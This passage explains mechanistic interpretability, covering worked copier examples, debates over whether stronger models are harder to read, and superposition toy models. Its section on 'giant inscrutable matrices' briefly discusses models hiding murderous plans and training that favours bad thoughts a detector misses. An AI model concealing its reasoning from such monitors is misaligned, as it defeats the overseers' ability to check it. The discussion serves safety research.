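# Are neural networks too tangled to interpret, and does opacity grow with model power?

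## What a trained network is, and what it would mean to read one

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers. No person chooses these numbers. An automatic procedure called training adjusts them until the program does its job well. Neural networks recognise images, play games and produce the text of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from the numbers how a network does what it does. Researchers disagree about how well this can work. Some compare the inside of a trained network to spaghetti code, a programmers' term for software too tangled to follow, and some expect the tangle to get worse as networks become more powerful.

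### Weights, activations and training

A network works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, one number for each of its units, or neurons. A neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant of its own, and puts the total through a simple fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. For an input x, a layer with weight matrix W and constants b therefore computes

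h = ReLU(Wx + b)

and the next layer takes h as its own input. People read the numbers in the last layer as the answer, for instance a score for "cat", or a score for each word that could come next.

The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends and determine what the network computes. The values in h are activations, which change with every input. Large language models have billions or even trillions of parameters, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. Anyone with the model file can print every parameter and record every activation for any prompt. A neuroscientist with the same access to a brain would have a perfect wiring map and an electrode on each neuron. Yet nobody can predict from a printout of these numbers how a large model will respond to a new prompt.

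Training starts from random parameters. The procedure runs the network on examples and measures its error with a loss function L, which is large when the outputs are bad. Calculus then gives the gradient of L, which shows for each parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way downhill,

new θ = old θ − η × (gradient of L at old θ)

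where θ stands for all the parameters together and η is a small step size. For a language model the error concerns the next word of a text, and the procedure repeats the exercise trillions of times.

The standard loss depends only on the network's outputs, so two settings of the weights that give the same outputs have the same loss, however different they look to a reader. Programmers name variables and split code into functions so that people can maintain it later, but gradient descent doesn't optimize for readability unless researchers add it to the loss.

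People understand how neural networks are trained far better than they understand the trained networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights.

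Storing a program as weights does not by itself make it hard to read. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) examined a small network for the video game Breakout whose weights a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote directly, without training. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights differ from zero, and only 6 of the 32 neurons in its first layer do anything. A network of the same shape that learned the game by trial and error uses nearly all its weights, most of them tiny. But on handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program behind it, the networks Astra wrote got about 50% right, compared with 97% for a trained one.

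### What spaghetti code is, and how much of it could apply

The phrase comes from programs full of jumps. When a programmer working in binary had forgotten some instructions, they would overwrite one instruction with a jump to an empty stretch of memory, put the missing ones there, and jump back. After enough of these repairs, the path of control through the program was as tangled as spaghetti in a can.

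Programmers now use the term more loosely for any software without visible structure. *Big Ball of Mud* (Foote and Yoder, 1997) describes systems whose distant parts share information "promiscuously", until nearly everything important is global or duplicated. A Microsoft article for software developers (2011) lists hidden dependencies between parts, duplicated data and code, and layers that nobody can clearly identify as characteristics of such software. It is hard to maintain because a change in one place can break something far away.

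Tangled jumps have no equivalent in a basic neural network, which runs its layers in the same order for every input. The other complaints could carry over. A neuron with a thousand inputs depends on all of them, and although each dependency is recorded as a weight in the file, a reader cannot tell by looking which ones matter. Researchers have also found duplicated logic in language models. Quanta Magazine reports independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing, and different procedures for slight variations of one task. Edits can also have side effects at a distance. Even with strong evidence that a concept sits in one part of a model, researchers can sometimes alter the model's knowledge of it by editing another part. These cases show that such problems occur, but not how common they are. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues,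 2025) went further and turned the comparison into a general hypothesis about networks trained in the usual way.

The analogy to spaghetti code is weak in one respect, because spaghetti code had an author who usually knew at the time what each patch was for. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likens interpretability to recovering source code from a compiled program, which has the same weakness because a person wrote that source code. Nobody wrote the source code of a trained network, so there may or may not be a tidy program to recover.

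### Two networks that copy

Even a network that handles only two numbers can be tangled. Suppose a network should return its inputs, x₁ and x₂, unchanged after passing them through two hidden neurons (neurons between input and output) without any ReLU. The simplest solution, the plain copier, uses the identity matrix in both layers. Hidden neuron 1 holds x₁, hidden neuron 2 holds x₂, and the output layer passes them on.

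The mixed copier does the same job with a first weight matrix whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its hidden neurons hold the sum and the difference:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂

Its output layer uses half of the same matrix, which undoes the mixing:

y₁ = ½h₁ + ½h₂ = x₁ and y₂ = ½h₁ − ½h₂ = x₂

The copiers agree on every possible input, so no test of their behaviour can tell them apart, and both have a loss of zero. But in the mixed copier no hidden neuron stands for either number. For the input (3, 5), the insides look like this:

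| | Plain copier | Mixed copier |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 3, 5 | 8, −2 |
| Output | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Output with hidden neuron 1 set to zero | 0, 5 | −1, 1 |
| Output with hidden neuron 2 set to zero | 3, 0 | 4, 4 |

Blanking a neuron removes only one number in the plain copier but spoils both in the mixed copier. Doubling the weight that carries x₁ into hidden neuron 1 makes the plain copier return 2x₁ and x₂, while the mixed copier returns 1.5x₁ and x₂ + 0.5x₁. Even with only eight weights, the mixed copier has the problem the maintenance programmer complained about, because changing a weight that touches only x₁ also corrupts the copy of x₂.

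Any invertible matrix followed by its inverse copies the numbers perfectly. There are infinitely many such pairs, all with zero loss, and gradient descent stops at whichever one it reaches. Starting from random weights, it would almost never reach the identity.

Real language models keep part of this freedom. Their layers add results to a list of numbers called the residual stream, and Barez and colleagues note that rotating the axes of this list preserves the computation. ReLU removes some of the freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. If we apply ReLU to the mixed copier's hidden neurons, the −2 becomes 0, and the network outputs (4, 4) instead of copying (3, 5). Single neurons in layers with ReLU are therefore more likely to mean something on their own.

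A neuron does not always correspond to a single feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. The mixed copier is a mild case, since it has as many neurons as numbers to store, and a reader who finds the right matrix can undo the mixing. A network may also hold more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. In that case, no rotation can give each feature its own neuron.

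### Features, circuits and ablation

A reader can still find x₁ in the mixed copier by looking at both hidden neurons together. Raising x₁ by one changes the pair of activations by (1, 1), and raising x₂ by one changes it by (1, −1), so each number has its own direction. This is why a feature is usually defined as a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, that changing the feature's activation should change the corresponding behaviour. The meaning of the word is not settled, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) records uses in which a feature is a single neuron, a direction, or a node in a circuit. This is partly because the obvious components of a network, such as neurons and parameters, often fail to match meaningful roles, as *Mechanistic Interpretability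 Needs Philosophy* (2025) observes.

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable behaviour. Olah and colleagues describe it as a set of features and the weights between them. For example, the curve detectors they studied in InceptionV1 take most of their input from earlier neurons that detect lines and simpler curves.

Ablation means removing or blanking a component to see what the network can no longer do, as in the lower rows of the table. The crudest method is to set an activation to zero, but this can push a large model into a state that never arises in normal use, and the damage may then have little to do with the component's role. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes an alternative called resampling, which substitutes the activation from a different input of the same kind. If a behaviour disappears under either method, the component was necessary under the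 conditions of the test, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that another feature might compensate on other inputs. If the behaviour persists, the component may still have been contributing to it before the ablation, because researchers have seen other parts of a model take over from a part they had switched off.

### What would count as an explanation

An explanation of a network should predict its behaviour, keep predicting it when someone alters the network's internals, and be shorter than the network. "It copies its input" is short and predicts the mixed copier's behaviour perfectly, but it does not predict what happens when hidden neuron 2 is switched off. "One neuron holds the sum, the other the difference, and the output layer recombines them" does predict the result, (4, 4). This explanation is hardly shorter than a list of the network's eight weights, but a network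 that small doesn't need a shorter description. For a network with a billion weights, brevity is the main reason to want an explanation. A full printout of the parameters meets the first two conditions, since it is the network, but Lillicrap and Kording observe that people who have one still do not feel they grasp how the network works.

In practice, passing these tests is a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues score necessity by how much of the performance disappears when a circuit is ablated, and sufficiency by how much remains when everything outside it is replaced. They report that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour and is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once. Olah and colleagues used a more demanding test for curve detectors, setting the weights by hand from their account of how the detectors work. The result closely mimicked the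 originals, although many of the smaller original weights remained unexplained.

The written Breakout network is an example of complete success in reading a network. Goworek and colleagues gave its weights to two language models, which translated them into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs work out the column where the ball will land, move the paddle there and ignore the bricks. They match the network even on board positions that cannot occur in the game.

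Networks with trained weights are harder to work with. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave Astra 1,461 problems that involved building, repairing and analysing small networks. Astra solved all 448 problems that could be answered from the supplied weights alone, and 241 of its 243 failures involved networks with trained weights. Training may not be the only cause, because 228 of the failures were on problems that also depended on real data Astra could not see.

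Some networks may have no short explanation. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody knows such a list for Go, and any short list would leave out a lot of information. They expect systems that do many things at a human level to be even harder to compress than a Go program. The blogger Gyges goes further in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, arguing that if a system is fully optimised, with nothing wasted, the only correct explanation of what it does is the whole system.

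This worry differs from the one about spaghetti code, which is longer than it needs to be and which someone could in principle tidy. Gyges's system is already as short as possible, so tidying would achieve nothing. Language models contain duplicate components, which suggests that real networks have not reached that limit, but removing the duplicates would not by itself make the rest readable.

### What "harder with more power" could mean

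"Harder to interpret" covers at least two quantities. Effort is the work needed to explain one given behaviour of a model. Coverage is the share of everything the model does that somebody has explained. They can move separately, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a team has 1,000 hours to spend on each model:

| Model | Behaviours | Hours to explain one | Explained in 1,000 hours | Coverage |
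|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 20 | 50 | 50% |
| Large | 10,000 | 20 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Large, with better tools | 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 1% |

Explaining one behaviour takes the same effort in the large model as in the small one, but coverage, the share of behaviours explained, falls a hundredfold because the large model does more things. Better tools that halve the effort only raise coverage to 1%. Interpretability is therefore much worse in the large model if measured by coverage, but no worse if measured by effort per behaviour.

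Real behaviours can't be counted as units of equal weight, so coverage is much harder to measure than the table makes it look. (Barez and colleagues use "behavioural coverage" more narrowly, for the fraction of inputs within one behaviour on which a circuit has a real effect.) Published figures for effort are biased because researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that this gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be.

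"More powerful" also has two meanings: size, which is the number of parameters, and capability, which is what the model can do. They usually rise together, but not always. The two Breakout networks have the same number of weights, yet in the original experiment at MIT the written one scored 517 and the trained one 25. Goworek and colleagues think the training was poorly tuned, which would lower the score without changing the network's size. They also suspect that the language models' new skill at writing weights came from further training of existing models, because successive versions from the same company split text into pieces in the same way, which suggests that the underlying model had not changed.

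In the argument from compression, Lillicrap and Kording expect long explanations because the world is complicated and a capable system has to absorb a lot of it. This reasoning is about capability, so it gives no grounds for expecting a network with ten times the parameters and the same narrow job to need an explanation ten times as long.

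## Early expectations: would stronger networks be harder to understand? (2017–2023)

Lillicrap and Kording's compression argument suggests that networks get steadily harder to explain as they become more capable. Chris Olah, whose team did the work on curve detectors, had sketched a more hopeful picture for a talk in about 2017. His optimism was unusual. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could work out what networks were doing inside.

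### A curve with a valley in it

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, by the researcher Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019), gave the first published account of the sketch, and Olah confirmed in a comment that it was pretty accurate. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly anything a person can.) The sketch is a graph that plots how easy models are to interpret against how strong they are. The line starts high because very simple models are easy to interpret. In linear regression, for example, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each weight shows how much its input counts. As models get stronger, the line drops into a valley, climbs to a second peak around human-level performance, and then falls again.

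Olah's explanation for the valley is that models there lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused substitutes. In a hypothetical example, a classifier too small to represent "dog" might combine evidence from fur texture, green backgrounds and floppy outlines. Someone inspecting it would find these partial clues but no dog detector. A stronger model can represent the concept itself, which a person can recognise. Olah expected the concepts in models beyond human level to stay crisp but become alien.

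The examples behind the curve are image classifiers. The simplest classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and has no hidden layer. It scores each of the ten digits with a weighted sum of the pixels, so the weights for "3" can be displayed as a picture showing which pixels count for and against it. Olah found that adding a single hidden layer makes the model very hard to understand. Large convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, are perhaps slightly easier, because some of the filters make sense to a person. AlexNet, which won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, has quite a few recognisable neurons, and InceptionV1, from 2014, is clearer.

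InceptionV1 classifies images more accurately than AlexNet with roughly a tenth of the parameters, so extra parameters can't be what made it clearer. The examples also record only how meaningful the neurons looked to one very experienced reader, not how much effort it took to interpret them or how much of each network could be interpreted. In a later discussion, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah warned that the observations were not systematic and that people shouldn't take the graph too seriously, since it was "just a vague idea which may or may not be true".

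In the same comment, Olah listed rival explanations for the pattern, with different implications for stronger models. If the valley comes from confused concepts, more capability should remove it. If it comes from overfitting, in which a network learns quirks of its training examples, the remedy is harder data, and a strong model with too little data could be as hard to understand as a weak one. The clearer models may also just have had less superposition. Overfitting could make superposition worse, because features that detect very specific cases are rarely active, which makes them easy to pack together. Or the pattern might be peculiar to vision models, perhaps only to the ones Olah studied. Olah suspected a mixture of these explanations.

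Even at the second peak, Olah expected the work to be slow. Hubinger describes the goal as a kind of reverse compilation, which turns a network back into code that people can read, and that code might be as long as the Linux kernel (tens of millions of lines). Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, proposed judging success by whether a readable network could replace the original with no loss of accuracy. Olah thought that people willing to inspect every neuron could explain everything, though only with enormous effort.

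Past the peak, interpreting a network would take more effort. When a commenter asked about AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go far better than any person, Olah guessed that it uses concepts human players lack. Olah hoped people could still learn such concepts, but thought they would take "more and more effort to understand". Hubinger thought even this decline in interpretability might disappear if people had help from AI.

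Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, doubted that crisp concepts were enough to make a network understandable. People have concepts that other people grasp easily, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring and chemistry. Likewise, a network could represent "dog" cleanly without its weights showing much about how it builds the concept. Olah's team had found its circuits by inspecting weights and neurons by hand, and Filan did not expect that to scale. Go was also discouraging, because players had learned a lot from watching Go programs play but, as far as Filan knew, nobody had yet learned anything new about the game by looking inside them.

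Olah's confidence came partly from experience. In 2013 many people thought really understanding vision models was impossible. Olah's first three years or so of work included many false starts, one of which was visualising very small networks, which lie in the valley of the curve. Olah conceded that the methods might still fail on language models, systems that plan, or very large networks.

### Language models seem to run the other way

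Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, thinks the curve is wrong for language. In an exchange reproduced in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Nanda points out that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, "which is completely unlike images". (The transformer is the design behind language models such as ChatGPT, and the large ones stack dozens of layers.)

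The other participant replied that the curve could fit this, since tiny transformers might sit on the first peak while large ones were still in the valley. But then the curve rules out very little. Its horizontal axis has no scale, so one can place a model that is easy to interpret on either peak, and one that is hard to interpret in the valley or beyond the second peak. "Human level" doesn't fix a model's position either, because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was superhuman in some respects and well below human level in others.

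It is still unclear why small language models are easier to interpret than small image models. One participant had analyzed a tiny network for modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2), found it very clean, and guessed that separate symbols, such as numbers and words, suit tidy logical procedures. An image is thousands of brightness values, and a network has to use many of its parameters to turn them into anything meaningful. Olah attributed most of the difficulty in language models to superposition, because their features are typically active much more rarely than those of vision models.

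Someone else proposed changing the vertical axis to show the amount of capability people understand rather than the share. Suppose researchers explain all ten behaviours of a tiny transformer and 500 of the 10,000 behaviours of a large one. They have explained fifty times as many behaviours in the large model, but coverage has dropped from 100% to 5%. In this invented example, the count rises as in Olah's curve, but Nanda's objection holds for coverage. Researchers began testing the curve with proper measurements in 2023.

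### Simple rules, complicated products

Nobody in this debate complained that the training procedure was hard to understand. Lillicrap and Kording made a similar conjecture about the brain, that the rules by which it develops and learns may be far easier to understand than the resulting connections and responses. They estimated that human DNA holds at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits of information, much of it redundant, so most of what an adult knows has to come from somewhere else. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, often belong to children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. People are probably not born knowing these facts, and no general principle implies them, so a brain or network that knows about balloons has to store them more or less one by one.

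Some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain at a middle level, much as physicists use quantities like temperature to predict what a gas will do without tracking individual atoms. Lillicrap and Kording answer that this works for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and past events soon stop affecting them, whereas each brain cell may be unique and affected by events as far back as birth. They also note that engineers could not readily compress networks for classifying photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and that people couldn't understand even the compressed versions.

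Lillicrap and Kording would count an intermediate language as useful if it let programmers write a powerful network directly, without training it. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra succeeded with Breakout and failed with handwritten digits, which roughly fits their argument about where the boundary lies. They left the general case open. People might one day understand such networks, somebody might prove that people can't, or only a superhuman AI might manage it. Researchers did later prove some limits.

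Understanding the recipe helps engineers build the next network. It doesn't tell them whether the one they have just trained will do something dangerous.

### Giant inscrutable matrices

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known complaint of this kind in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He writes that nobody has any idea what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers, and that graphs of where a layer focuses its attention don't show whether the system was planning to kill us.

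High coverage is not enough for this purpose. Even if a team could explain 99% of a model's behaviours in an hour each, the plan that matters could be in the other 1%. Yudkowsky adds that finding a murderous plan in a medium-strength system doesn't show anyone how to build a strong system without one. Developers also can't just train a system until a detector stops finding bad thoughts, because this partly favours bad thoughts that the detector misses. These objections would still apply if interpretability tools became much better.

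Yudkowsky also expects the contents to be alien. He thinks GPT-3's thoughts would very likely not translate into human ones, even if someone could see past the numbers. This is a factual disagreement with Olah, whose curve places alien concepts beyond human-level performance, not in a language model from 2020. Some evidence favours Olah. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the blogger 1a3orn (2023) points out that OpenAI's interpretability team had found neurons for notions as abstract as "Pokémon" and "Catholicism" two years earlier. But finding neurons for recognisable concepts falls far short of being able to read a network's plans.

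Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, expected language models to be messy inside. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he compares them to codebases that run on decades-old hacks and coincidences but look fine until somebody reads the code. He goes beyond the earlier spaghetti-code comparison and claims that the mess is inefficient and error-prone, so anyone who untangled a network to make it safer would also learn how to make it more capable. He offers no measurements and relies on the general experience that complicated processes look horrifying up close.

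If Soares is right that tangles reduce performance, stronger networks might be less tangled than weaker ones, at least until they reach the limit Gyges describes, where no waste is left to remove. As evidence of understanding, Soares would want more than a list of recognisable neurons. For example, researchers could write small programs by hand that do things only training could do before, or predict strange failures before anyone has observed them.

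### Would anything else be easier to read?

A complaint about matrices matters more if something else would be better. Logic and probability are the usual candidates, because their models look readable. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that the labels create this impression. In a typical model, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. With letters in place of the names, the model is

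A → B, A → C, B → D, C → D, D → E

and every calculation comes out as before. The same diagram could describe someone's sleep: the season affects the room temperature and how much they exercise, both affect how well they sleep, and sleep affects the next day's work. A programmer supplied the connection with rain by choosing a name. Wentworth's point is that we can't check whether a variable labelled "tree" really tracks trees any more easily than we can check a neuron.

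This is right about meaning, but the diagram is useful even without labels. It shows that switching off C can affect D and E but not B, so a reader can predict the results of some interventions without knowing what any letter stands for. That is hard to do with a thousand neurons that all feed into one another. Steven Byrnes made a related point in a comment on Wentworth's essay. He argued that a probabilistic model with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to understand than a network with 5,000, but that nobody can read either one if the model needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion. Wentworth's argument is therefore strongest when the alternative also has to learn billions of connections from data. It applies much less to small models that people build by hand, which really are easier to read.

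1a3orn goes further and argues that giant matrices may be the best option available, because every generally intelligent thing we know of consists of a massive number of simple connected units. Researchers spent years devising specialised systems for translation, speech and vision, but within a few years networks that a student could put together overtook them. 1a3orn accepts that this isn't proof. Artificial networks are also the easiest connected systems to inspect. The neurons of a brain fire at different times, and in some physical devices it could be very hard even to read the strength of one connection.

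Researchers have much better access to artificial networks than to brains, which makes each experiment easier to run but doesn't guarantee that they will understand what they find. They can inspect every part of the mixed copier, for example, but its neurons still don't stand for its inputs. *The limited upside of interpretability* also treats biology as the best comparison for large networks, but concludes more cautiously that coarse models of a complex system have a realistic chance of staying reliable in new conditions but are limited in scope. Researchers may therefore have to give up coverage to get explanations they can depend on.

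1a3orn's central claim is that the difficulty comes from the subject matter. Any model that predicted all of human writing as well as GPT-4 would have to encode an understanding of the entire world, so 1a3orn is confident that it would be hard to interpret at first, whatever it was made of. This argument, which is similar to the one about balloons, is a good reason to expect a full explanation to be long. But trained networks could still be more complicated than their subject requires. The plain copier and the mixed copier do the same job, but only the mixed one is tangled. Language models also contain duplicate circuits, which the subject matter doesn't explain.

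The essay ends with an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's tables of observations, declares the stars inscrutable and recommends a different approach. Kepler soon uses the same tables to find his laws. But Kepler succeeded because planets follow simple laws, while much of what a language model has to store is more like the facts about balloons.

### Building only what one can check

Another reply is that trained networks are hard to read because of the way people make them. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Ben Pace observed that it is typically very hard to secure a codebase you are given without security built in. He was referring to Olah's hope of translating a network into code, so the problem would remain even if the translation succeeded. The alternative is to restrict from the start how networks are built, so that engineers can check the result.

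One way to guarantee that programs finish is to allow only loops that repeat a fixed number of times. Nobody then has to study a program to know that it will finish. If programmers may use any loop, it can be hard to tell whether even a tiny program will finish. For example, a program could start with a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture is that this program finishes for every starting number, and nobody has proved it in more than eighty years.

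Anyone can understand every step of that program, so coverage is complete with very little effort, but this did not give mathematicians a proof that it always stops. We can also prove something about a system without understanding most of it. If a controller's last step caps its output at 10, the controller will never output 11, no matter how tangled the network before that step is. Proof of safety is therefore separate from both effort and coverage, and the case for restricted design rests on proof.

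The weak point of this approach is that nobody can state "never plans to harm people" as exactly as "never outputs 11." The case for restriction also assumes that some restricted method can produce a system as capable as a language model, but the hand-built systems in 1a3orn's history were not that capable. A compromise would be to restrict only the part of the system that sets goals and makes decisions, which might be small enough to check, and let the system's knowledge of the world be as complicated as it needs to be. This requires keeping the two parts separate, but training an ordinary language model shapes its knowledge and its decisions together in one set of weights.

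In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Cole Wyeth (2025) thinks that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise from the outside. One reason is Shane Legg's theorem that a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. The theorem limits how short such a program can be, but doesn't prevent it from having readable parts. Wyeth also argues that starting with a short algorithm may not make it any safer, because safety depends on what the algorithm optimises, and a complicated algorithm that optimises the same thing may be about as safe.

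## Superposition: how networks store more features than they have neurons (2022)

Olah blamed superposition for most of the difficulty of reading language models. This claim is hard to check in a real model, because nobody has a list of the features it contains. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues, including Olah, instead trained very small networks on made-up data, so they knew every feature in advance.

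### The toy model

The network has to squeeze a list of n numbers through a smaller number of hidden neurons, m, and then restore the list. Each number xᵢ stands for one feature, such as a floppy ear in a picture. The hidden neurons hold h = Wx, and the output is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, an arrow in a space with one axis per hidden neuron. Multiplying by Wᵀ (W with rows and columns swapped) measures how far h points along each arrow. The output for feature i, before the constant bᵢ and the ReLU are applied, is the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ over all features j. The term with j = i carries the feature itself, and the other terms are interference. Interference vanishes if all the arrows are at right angles to each other, but a space with m neurons can fit only m such arrows.

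In the made-up data, each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Many real features seem to be sparse in this sense. Most words in a text, for instance, don't refer to Martin Luther King. The loss adds up the squared errors, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two hidden neurons to represent five features. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important features on separate axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored the four most important features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

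Two features stored as opposite arrows need only one neuron, with weights 1 and −1. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the neuron holds 1 and the outputs are ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(−1) = 0, which match the inputs. If both features are active at strength 1, they cancel and both outputs are 0 instead of 1. The scheme depends on the ReLU, since without it the second output in the first case would be −1. Versions of the network without a ReLU never stored more features than they had neurons.

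For inputs with a single feature active at full strength, the loss splits into two parts:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first part gets smaller as the network stores more features, and the second gets bigger as their arrows overlap. Arrows more than 90 degrees apart have a negative overlap, which the ReLU removes at no cost, and a negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps.

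Sparsity matters because two rare features are active together much less often than either one is active. Suppose two features share a neuron and each is independently active on 1% of inputs. Storing the second feature improves the output on about 1% of inputs and spoils it on about 0.01%, where both are active. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) used this comparison in *Emergent phases of superposition* to show that storing only as many features as there are neurons is never optimal when features are rare and independent.

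In a toy model with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons, Elhage and colleagues found that features settled into surprisingly tidy arrangements: triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and opposite pairs, with sudden jumps between them. They suspected that this geometry was partly specific to the toy model, but were more confident that superposition itself occurs in real networks.

### Five features on two neurons

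In an idealised version of the pentagon, five arrows of length 1 point at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The overlap of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for arrows two steps apart. A bias of −0.309 on every output cancels the overlap between neighbours.

| Active features (strength 1) | Output at 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
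| 0° | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° and 72° | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° and 144° | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the network reconstructs it as 1 − 0.309 = 0.691 instead of 1, and the other four outputs are correctly zero. When two neighbouring features are active, it reconstructs both exactly, because each adds 0.309 to the other. Training can correct the single-feature error by making the arrows about 1.2 times as long and setting the bias to −0.447.

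The network fails in the last row. Each of the two active features receives 1 − 0.809 − 0.309, which is negative, so the network outputs 0 for both. The feature between them is inactive but receives 0.309 twice, so after the bias the network outputs 0.309 for it. A cleverer way of reading the two neurons would not help, because the arrows at 0 and 144 degrees add up to an arrow at 72 degrees with length 0.618, and the feature at 72 degrees produces the same arrow when it is active alone at strength 0.618.

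How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each is active 1% of the time, two or more are active together on about 0.1% of inputs, and only half of the possible pairs are harmful. If each is active 20% of the time, two or more coincide on about 26% of inputs, and the harm from the pentagon arrangement outweighs its benefit.

Neither neuron in the pentagon stands for a single feature. The first holds the horizontal part of each arrow, so its value is 1 for the feature at 0 degrees, 0.309 for those at 72 and 288, and −0.809 for the other two. Ablating this neuron therefore gives confusing results. When the feature at 0 degrees is active, its output drops to zero. When the feature at 72 degrees is active, its output drops only from 0.691 to 0.595, but the output for the absent feature at 144 degrees rises to 0.25. Rotation can't untangle the pentagon as it can the mixed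 copier, because five arrows can't all line up with two axes.

### How many directions there are

Two dimensions have room for only a few arrows that are nearly at right angles to one another. In a space with many dimensions, the number of such arrows can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, a fact related to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

One way to see this is to pick arrows at random. In d dimensions, two random arrows of length 1 typically overlap by around 1/√d, and the chance that they overlap by more than some limit ε, in either direction, is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). A set of N arrows contains fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs over the limit is less than N²exp(−dε²/2). If N is at most exp(dε²/4), this expected number is less than 1, so some set of N arrows has no pair over the limit.

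If we allow overlaps up to 0.2 (angles between about 78 and 102 degrees), this argument guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions. Doubling the number of neurons to 2,000 squares the guaranteed number of directions, to about 485 million.

A network can't use all of these features at once, because small overlaps add up. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, studied the toy model with features that are simply on or off, and proved how many can be on before the output misidentifies them. If the active features are chosen at random, their interference partly cancels, and d neurons storing n features can usually handle on the order of d/log n active ones. For the worst combination of features, the interference all adds up in the same direction, and even the most evenly spread arrows guarantee a correct output only up to order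 √d active features. Leaving out constant factors, 10,000 neurons that store a million features could handle about 700 active features in the random case but only about 100 in the worst case.

When features outnumber neurons, some neurons must represent several features. Elhage and colleagues found that this happens even when a ReLU on the hidden layer encourages features to line up with neurons. In a network with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when inputs were dense, but neurons became polysemantic as inputs got sparser. At some sparsity levels, the same network contained both kinds of neuron. InceptionV1 fits this pattern, since the share of polysemantic neurons rises in its later layers, which detect rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges.

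The toy features occur independently, which real ones don't. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network to store which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. They found that interference between related words can help. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so a network can let "December" contribute to its output for "Christmas". The names of the months ended up in order around a circle, and other related words formed clusters. Some of the overlap in a real network may therefore reflect meaning rather than noise.

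### Other reasons for polysemantic neurons

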